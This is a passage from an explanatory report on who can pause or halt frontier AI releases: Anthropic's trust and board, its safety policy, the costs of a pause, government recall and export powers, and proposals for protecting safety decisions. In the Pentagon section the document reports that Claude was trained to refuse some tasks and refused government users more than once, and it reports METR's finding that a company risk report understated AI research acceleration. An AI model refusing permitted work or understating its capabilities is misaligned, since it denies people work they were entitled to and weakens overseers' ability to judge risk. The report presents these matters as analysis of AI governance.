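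By September 2026, loops found, the charter no longer contained the 85% rule or any other provision that let the other shareholders override the trust. The trust's stock could be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock. loops inferred that any remaining way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its October filing.

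Even if an 85% vote remained in the trust agreement, the founder share would have changed what it means. Suppose the 85% is a share of all general votes. Public shareholders have at most 49.9%, so they could never reach it alone. The founders would have to join them and would also need

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 70%

of the Class A votes. If the count instead left out the Class F share, as another clause in the trust agreement does, the founders' own Class A stock would take them most of the way to the 15% needed to block a change, at least until they gave it away.

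Before the IPO, a large enough group of investors could in principle have ended the trust against the founders' wishes. Now the founders and employees are best placed to overrule it. According to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". This is a weaker investor check than Fried and Reiter favoured.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone who does not care about the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose but, as at any Delaware public benefit corporation, they could use that purpose to justify either a pause or a release.

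### Is the trust too weak?

Some critics think the trustees have the wrong expertise. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke was chairman of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

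Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who writes about AI safety, argued that the trust had strong expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption but less in the danger of losing control of AI. He acknowledged that Bernanke had endorsed a book on that danger. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

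The trustees choose directors and may not need to evaluate models themselves, but the directors they have chosen also come mostly from other fields. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Another, Reed Hastings, co-founded Netflix. By comparison, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have both done technical AI research. Anthropic's directors can ask experts for help, but they will find it harder to tell when management's experts are wrong.

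A second doubt is whether the trustees are independent. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees now elect their successors and serve one-year terms. Investors cannot vote out a trustee, but the other trustees can decline to renew a trustee's term. The founders' influence on new appointments is harder to judge from outside.

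An outsider would also struggle to make the trustees do their job. Sharma explains that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. That percentage excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Even if only half of its stock counted, 10% would cost about $75 billion, more than the $53 billion that SpaceX's 3% rule requires.

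The trustees, the company and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement. If the trustees neglected their duties, the others who could act would be the founders and the executives the trustees are meant to supervise. A member of the public who feared Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model would have no standing under the agreement.

The trust still has strengths. Its power comes from its own class of stock, so an investor who bought every Class A share could not dismiss the directors the trust chose. The independent directors of Ben and Jerry's had no such protection when Magnum rewrote the bylaws. The trustees also have no Anthropic stock that could lose value in a pause, while the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

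The trust has appointed directors, but it is not known to have removed one over a safety dispute. Until it makes a decision that management opposes, nobody can be sure the founders and employees would let that decision stand.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company. Anthropic has used the exemption this brings to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, even though the trust's control of the board was meant to limit the founders' influence.

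### Who approves a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. It makes these choices case by case, and the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee them.

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and tell the board and the trustees afterwards. Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a question like this. The directors could still forbid a release or fire Amodei, but they would have to step in themselves.

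The trustees have no general veto over models, but the policy requires their approval, along with the board's, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. So two accounts of the trust's role can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important company decisions. Popular AI points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

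The rule is well targeted because a company under competitive pressure is likely to argue that its model adds little danger when rivals will release something similar anyway. If it does, management has to convince people with no stake in the outcome. But somebody first has to decide whether the argument relies "heavily" on what rivals are doing. Management writes the risk report, so it may be able to avoid the vote by basing its case on something else. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

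The trustees also receive advance notice of some large transactions. Under the September charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and selling a majority of the company's shares. Transferring a model's weights out of Anthropic's control is one of the few decisions that a later board could not reverse, and the notice gives the trustees time to press or replace the directors they appointed before it happens.

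### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made its best-known decision to hold back a model when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave these organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

The concern had some basis. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

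The restriction on models this capable lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had used the delay to give defenders a head start and to prepare a safer product.

The restriction was also a fairly easy sacrifice, because Anthropic kept developing the model and could work with important customers while everyone else waited. Like OpenAI's pause that summer, it is good evidence that management will limit its own product when it sees a danger, but it does not show what would happen if management wanted to release a model and the trustees did not.

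In its filing, Anthropic cites as another example of restraint its decision not to develop image and video generators, which it considers commercially attractive, so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. The decision has presumably cost it some revenue, and it has spared the company the kind of trouble xAI had with Grok's images. But it is also an ordinary business decision, since many companies leave profitable markets to others so they can concentrate elsewhere.

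### Faster research and the refusal to slow down alone

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what current models had already done.

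Days earlier METR, an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal data, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

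METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This matters for shutdown authority because the directors and trustees depend on such reports. If management underestimates how quickly its systems are improving, even in good faith, the people above it may think they have more time to intervene than they do.

Declaring the threshold met led to no visible pause, and Anthropic completed its share sale ten days later. As Mowshowitz reads it, using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic therefore expects to profit from the same development that its safety policy treats as a reason for extra care. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards keep pace with the research, but management has a strong motive to conclude that the safeguards have kept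 pace.

The company has also made clear that it does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" programme to apply across the industry. Anthropic had already argued, when it weakened its earlier promise to pause, that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones.

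The argument is reasonable for a company that is level with its competitors. If Anthropic stopped for six months and OpenAI and Google did not, customers and researchers might leave, and the world would be little safer. The argument is weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because stopping then delays a new danger for everyone. Anthropic accounts for this in its policy by promising to delay in some cases where no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. But Anthropic has to judge for itself how far ahead it is, and every developer can use the same reasoning to wait for the others to stop first.

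Anthropic's founders cannot blame their shareholders for this choice, because the founders control the general vote and have told investors to expect decisions that may cost money. Public investors could sell their shares in protest at a long pause, but they could not replace the people who ordered it. The obstacles to a long pause are competition and the company's bills.

### What a pause would cost

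In the draft filing that Ya Libnan describes, Anthropic warned investors that its governance might lead to decisions that hurt the company financially, even over the long term, and lower the value of their stock. The warning gives the company some legal protection if it holds back a profitable model, and it makes shareholders' complaints less sympathetic because they had been told of the risk. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

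The largest cost is computing power. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on it and will need more. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. The company is growing fast and expects to earn much more, but it has promised to pay for chips and data centres on the assumption that the growth will continue.

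Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, every AI company should work out how a 90-day delay would affect its finances. A rough estimate for Anthropic depends on when its payments fall due. Its $800 billion in computing bills would come to $20 billion a quarter if spread evenly over ten years, or $40 billion a quarter over five. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the IPO. With no revenue, that would cover the bills for about six quarters in the first case and three in the second.

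Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a single model for 90 days. Customers would keep paying for its existing models, and it could use the spare chips to serve them or to run safety tests. A pause of a year or more would be much harder, because customers could move to better models elsewhere while Anthropic still had bills to pay. If Anthropic had to decommission the models it already sells, it would also lose the revenue from them.

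Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and investors. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed in March to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. On the full $42 billion, this would add about $3.9 billion in a year. During what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate on new notes rises to 13%. At that rate, the full amount would grow by about $5.7 billion in a year.

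These notes make a short pause easier because they let Anthropic keep its chips without paying cash at once, but they make a long pause more dangerous because the debt keeps growing while the company earns less.

Google's funding creates a sharper conflict. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets, and that Anthropic redacted those targets in the public version of the contract. If Anthropic missed a target because it held back a model, it could lose funding when it most needed cash to sustain the delay. Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, so it might gain customers from the delay.

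Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity, and its stake cannot exceed 12%. Neither company's Class N stock gives it a vote for directors. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it helped defeat the board because OpenAI needed its computers and money. Anthropic depends on several suppliers, so each has less power to force a decision. But a long pause would strain its agreements with all of them at once.

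## Governments that can order a stop or punish one

A controlling shareholder can replace directors who want to stop an AI system, but cannot replace a regulator. If an official lawfully orders a model off the market, Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta does not let him override the order, because directors may not make a company break the law. However, few laws let an official halt a model, and most that could be used this way were written for other purposes.

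| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Penalty | Known use on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | For wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
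| US emergency economic powers | President | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Similar to export controls | None |
| US supply-chain security law | Head of a federal agency | Supply-chain risk to national security | Loss of the agency's business | Claude, March 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Suspension of the service | None at DeepSeek |

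### The European Commission's recall power

The EU's AI Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities. But the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first demand documents from a developer (*Article 91*). It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code (*Article 92*). Finally, it can request that the developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (*Article 93*).

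The same article lets the Commission require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The recall clause does not repeat that condition. A court reviewing a recall would probably still expect strong evidence, because a recall harms a business far more than required safeguards do.

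Before requesting anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter (clause reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). A developer can therefore often avoid a recall by negotiating.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act that summer, left the recall power in place.

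The recall power is untested and has clear limits. It covers only models on the European market, so a developer could withdraw from Europe and carry on elsewhere. It is poorly suited to stopping a training run in Texas or an internal test like the one that led OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. A recall also cannot retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

### American state laws on publishing and reporting

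California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks. None of the three laws gives an official the power to halt a model merely because it is dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects staff who raise concerns, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

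New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no state had required before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

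Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer that breaks a voluntary promise to halt under certain conditions, if the promise is in its published framework. But the developer writes the framework, and OpenAI left its duty to halt development out of the document it published to meet California's rules. The fine of up to $1 million is also tiny. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

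An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise the bill for covering models according to the computing power used in training. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly not have been covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, including activities unrelated to a particular model's properties, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders. Such a law could apply to dangerous internal work before there was any product to recall.

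State attorneys general have other tools. For example, an agreement lets California's attorney general enforce the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases. That agreement came from the attorneys general's authority over charities, which does not cover Meta or SpaceX.

### The export order that took two Claude models offline

The US government has no statute for recalling an AI model, but in June 2026 it got two withdrawn in a day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

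American export law can apply within the United States because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as a "deemed export". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier AI.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

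*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. If the report is right, Amazon, whose Anthropic shares carry no vote for directors, helped to stop two of Anthropic's models by going to the government.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't mention Fable 5. Four days after the letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice that it would begin restoring access the next day.

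This is the clearest case of a government overruling a frontier developer. The order took effect immediately even though Anthropic thought it was wrong, and no shareholder or trustee could have blocked it. But export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They depend on who receives a technology, so they would not obviously stop American staff from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

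**Other emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to cut off foreign customers or investors, but like export controls, it is poorly suited to stopping a purely domestic system. A wartime provision of the Communications Act lets the president close or take over some communications facilities, but nobody has tested whether it covers AI data centres. The Defense Production Act is meant to make companies supply the government, so it is more useful for keeping a model running than for stopping one.

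### Government requests without a published order

Much of the federal government's influence over AI releases comes from requests. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for national security vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Later that month, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

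Accounts conflict on how much control the Trump administration has over frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article doesn't name the models, so outsiders cannot check why officials objected or whether the companies could have refused.

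The cryptography case is better documented. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, asked developers to pause AI research into weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their progress was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

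Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop customers using their models to find such weaknesses.

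Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. But he called encryption a special case, so his answer doesn't mean OpenAI would accept a request to pause other research.

The NSA is now considering formal rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work and require that the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that they would fail because foreign companies could continue the same research. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

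If the sources are right, the pause went further than the June export order because it also applied to research inside the companies. The companies may have complied because they agreed with the NSA, or because they had learned from the June order what could happen if they refused.

### When Anthropic restricted military use

The government can also punish a company for imposing a restriction. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), a dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to an internal platform and objected to those terms.

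In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

The president and Hegseth then issued directives against the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

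The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results differed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that the "Department of War could just stop using Claude", but that the measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Lin (2026) said in the order that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to another supplier. On 27 August she permanently blocked one of the two designations. MeriTalk reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

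A month later the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law on the security of government technology. The law lets an agency head exclude a supplier after determining in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

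Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that it had refused government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions about regulation.

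On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The 180 days had passed by the time Anthropic filed the petition, and the department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

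Katsas's reasoning matters beyond this contract. If the risk that a supplier will withhold its model is a supply-chain risk, the department could exclude a developer because its safety committee has a credible power to restrict or withdraw a model already in military use. The law does not let the department force Anthropic to change Claude or to stop selling it to others, so the penalty is limited to lost business.

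### OpenAI's agreement and the role of conviction

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. Altman said the agreement also reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt treats the episode as a test of corporate structure. OpenAI had the most elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist, while Anthropic had a thinner structure and a leader willing to risk the business. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

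The timing supports him. Anthropic's trust could not have imposed the refusal in February, because the directors it chose did not become a majority of the board until April. There is also no public sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee tried to block the Pentagon deal.

Still, one dispute involving two companies cannot show whether conviction or corporate form explains what each did. OpenAI negotiated after watching a competitor lose its place, and it may have believed that its wording protected the same principles. Its committee's contract is unpublished, so the committee may have had no say over military customers, in which case the dispute did not test OpenAI's structure.

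A company's structure also affects whether its leader can act on his beliefs. Investors elected only one of Anthropic's directors and could not dismiss Amodei for turning down a customer. If investors had chosen the board, a chief executive with the same beliefs might have compromised or lost his job.

Goldblatt describes Anthropic's risk as "existential", and the February threats could have frightened off far more business than the Pentagon's. When Amodei refused, he could not have known that the $200 million contract would be worth little more than 1% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter alone, or that investors would still buy its shares in November.

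The same leaders also behaved differently when the government had more leverage. In June Anthropic obeyed an export order it publicly called mistaken, and by December both it and OpenAI had reportedly paused cryptography research. Conviction explains well why Anthropic refused a contract term, but it is a much weaker guide to what a developer will do when disobedience is a crime or when its leaders think the government may be right.

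### DeepSeek and Chinese regulators

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, also has a controlling owner. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. He controlled about 84% of DeepSeek, according to company records in early 2025.

Unlike the American states, China can suspend an AI service under rules written for the purpose. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. When a provider breaks the rules and other laws set no penalty, the authorities can order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service. No suspension of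 DeepSeek under these rules is publicly known.

The measures largely control content, and they exempt research and internal use that do not serve the public, so on paper they would do little to stop DeepSeek from training a dangerous model. But Chinese officials have other ways to put pressure on a company's owner. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public, and he gave up control in 2023.

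Liang's 84% stake in DeepSeek probably wouldn't protect him any better. Chinese regulators could close DeepSeek's app and website and forbid further releases, but companies abroad could keep running the open models they have already downloaded.

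## Proposals for protecting safety decisions from controlling owners

Few public officials can lawfully halt an AI model, so most reformers want to change who inside the company can refuse a release. Their proposals range from a new board committee to part-ownership by the government.

The proposals can be compared using a hypothetical company whose founder is chief executive, holds 60% of the votes and wants to release a new model. The safety staff have found that the model gives attackers real help in breaking into computer networks, and want to delay its release for three months while they build better safeguards. A rival plans to launch a similar model in two weeks.

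Under ordinary company law, the directors could forbid the release, but the founder, who holds 60% of the votes, could replace them with directors who would allow it, often by written consent without a meeting. The table shows what each proposal would change.

| Proposal | Who appoints the deciders | Who can remove them | What they are told | What they can order | If the company ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
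| Safety committee required by law | Shareholders, including the founder | Holders of most votes | Audit results, expert advice | Nothing, they only recommend | The full board decides |
| Protected veto body | Whoever the charter names | Nobody, except for cause | What their own staff find | A hold on release | A court enforces the charter |
| Company limited by guarantee | Members, who elect the board | Members | What management reports | Anything a board can | The board dismisses the chief executive |
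| Enforceable public benefit duties | Voters or a governor choose the official | Voters or a governor | Reports, complaints, documents they demand | Nothing directly, they ask a court | The court imposes penalties |
| Founder's extra votes expire | Shareholders, in proportion to their stakes | The same shareholders | What management reports | Anything a board can | The board dismisses the chief executive |
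| Equal votes on safety matters | Nobody, shareholders decide | Nobody | What the company discloses | Approval or refusal of a release | Shareholders sue |
| Golden share | The government | The next government | What its director on the board learns | A veto over listed decisions | The government enforces its agreement |
| Half-ownership by the public | The president, with Senate approval | Depends on the final law | What the directors it names learn | Whatever its votes can carry | It votes against the directors |

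### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their company law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the subject. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen base it on the audit, pay and nomination committees of listed companies. They accept that it would be a burden for start-ups that need their money to build models, but think the danger justifies it.

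The requirement would change practice at most developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published rules on whether a board risk committee had explicit responsibility for AI safety. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%, and no other company scored above 25%.

The committee that Fan and Nguyen describe, unlike OpenAI's, has no express power to halt a release. In the example, the three experts could recommend waiting and the other directors could outvote them. If the whole board sided with the experts, the founder could elect a new board. The law would require three new experts for the committee, but the founder could launch the model before finding them.

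Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight generally have to show bad faith. A written warning from the committee's three experts would help them argue that the directors had knowingly ignored a danger, although the suit would come after the release.

Lawmakers could make the committee much stronger by forbidding a release without its approval and treating an empty committee as a refusal. The founder would then need to find three recognised experts willing to approve a model that their predecessors had rejected. Fan and Nguyen suggest listing willing candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, but a trade body for investors seems a poor source of experts whose decisions may cost investors money.

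### A veto with its own staff and budget

A bolder plan would give a safety body a veto and make its members hard to dismiss. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests making existing safety teams "independent within the lab", on the model of independent government agencies. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for example, funds itself with interest from government securities, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only for cause.

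The article names OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group as candidates for this treatment. Under the Lawfare plan, OpenAI's management could not have rearranged the Preparedness team's work on its own, as it did in summer 2026.

Delaware law allows a company to write such a veto into its charter. The veto would need careful drafting, because an owner can use new eligibility rules against directors, as Magnum did at Ben and Jerry's. The charter would have to protect the body's terms, eligibility rules and money, and bar anyone from amending those protections without the consent of someone the founder does not control. An endowment would be safer than an annual budget. At a 5% return, $1 billion would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 a year each.

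With these protections, the body could delay the model's release for three months, and the founder could not lawfully overrule it. The founder could still argue in court that the veto did not cover this kind of danger, withhold test results, or try to turn the staff against the delay. A court might not rule before the rival's launch, so who could physically publish the model would matter. The company could set up its systems so that a release needed digital keys from both the veto body and management.

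Fried and Reiter's worry that mission guardians may do too much is most serious here, because nobody could easily dismiss a body that refused every model. One answer is to make long stops harder to order than short ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes such a system for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence. Any employee who feared an imminent and extreme danger could trigger a first halt through one designated contact, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to convince a civilian-led board, authorized by Congress, that the remaining risk was tolerable. The board would need a supermajority for its most consequential decisions.

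In a founder-controlled company, the founder is the most senior person and could end any pause at the last stage. The protected body would have to take the founder's place at that stage.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a milder design, an outside foundation whose members serve three-year terms and can be removed only by their fellow members. They would include a safety researcher, an institutional investor and someone from law or supervision. If the founder released a model without answering a safety question, the foundation would make that visible to customers and regulators, but it could not stop the release. It also would not inspect weights or certify models as safe.

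### A company without shareholders

After the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler argued in an article for Warwick Business School that AI developers should consider becoming companies limited by guarantee, the form DeepMind's founders once wanted. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members oversee the board but own no stock, so nobody can buy control.

Their precedents are Bupa, a British health insurer, and n2 Group, a technology company that owns a library of mathematical software used in finance and aerospace. Both show that the form can support a commercial business. Tate has an interest in the argument because he runs the Numerical Algorithms Group, after which the software is named.

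The founder in the example would not have a 60% stake to vote. The board could withhold the model and dismiss a chief executive who released it anyway. The founder's best response would be to fill the membership with allies. This would take time but might work, because under British law a simple majority of members can remove a director. To reduce this risk, Tate and Stadler suggest admitting only people with knowledge of governance or a record of community or nonprofit work.

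Raising money is the harder problem, because a company limited by guarantee has no shares to sell. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion from its offering in November 2026, and Bupa has never had to pay for anything like a frontier training run. An AI company limited by guarantee could borrow, or sell a licence to its technology as DeepMind proposed, but a lender or customer that could cut off its funds would gain influence over its decisions. If it created a subsidiary that could sell shares, its structure would be close to the one OpenAI adopted in 2019.

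Converting an existing company would be even harder. Converting Meta, for example, would require buying out shareholders whose stock is worth about $1.5 trillion, or persuading them to give it up. The form is more realistic for a new laboratory with public funding, or for a veto body that needs legal independence from the company it supervises.

### Public benefit duties that outsiders can enforce

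In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its mission. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, scholars therefore doubt that the law can hold directors accountable if they sacrifice the interests of everyone except shareholders. An obvious remedy is to let an attorney general or people endangered by the company's conduct sue as well.

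California's agreement with OpenAI, which the state can enforce in court, is a partial precedent. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from OpenAI during its restructuring.

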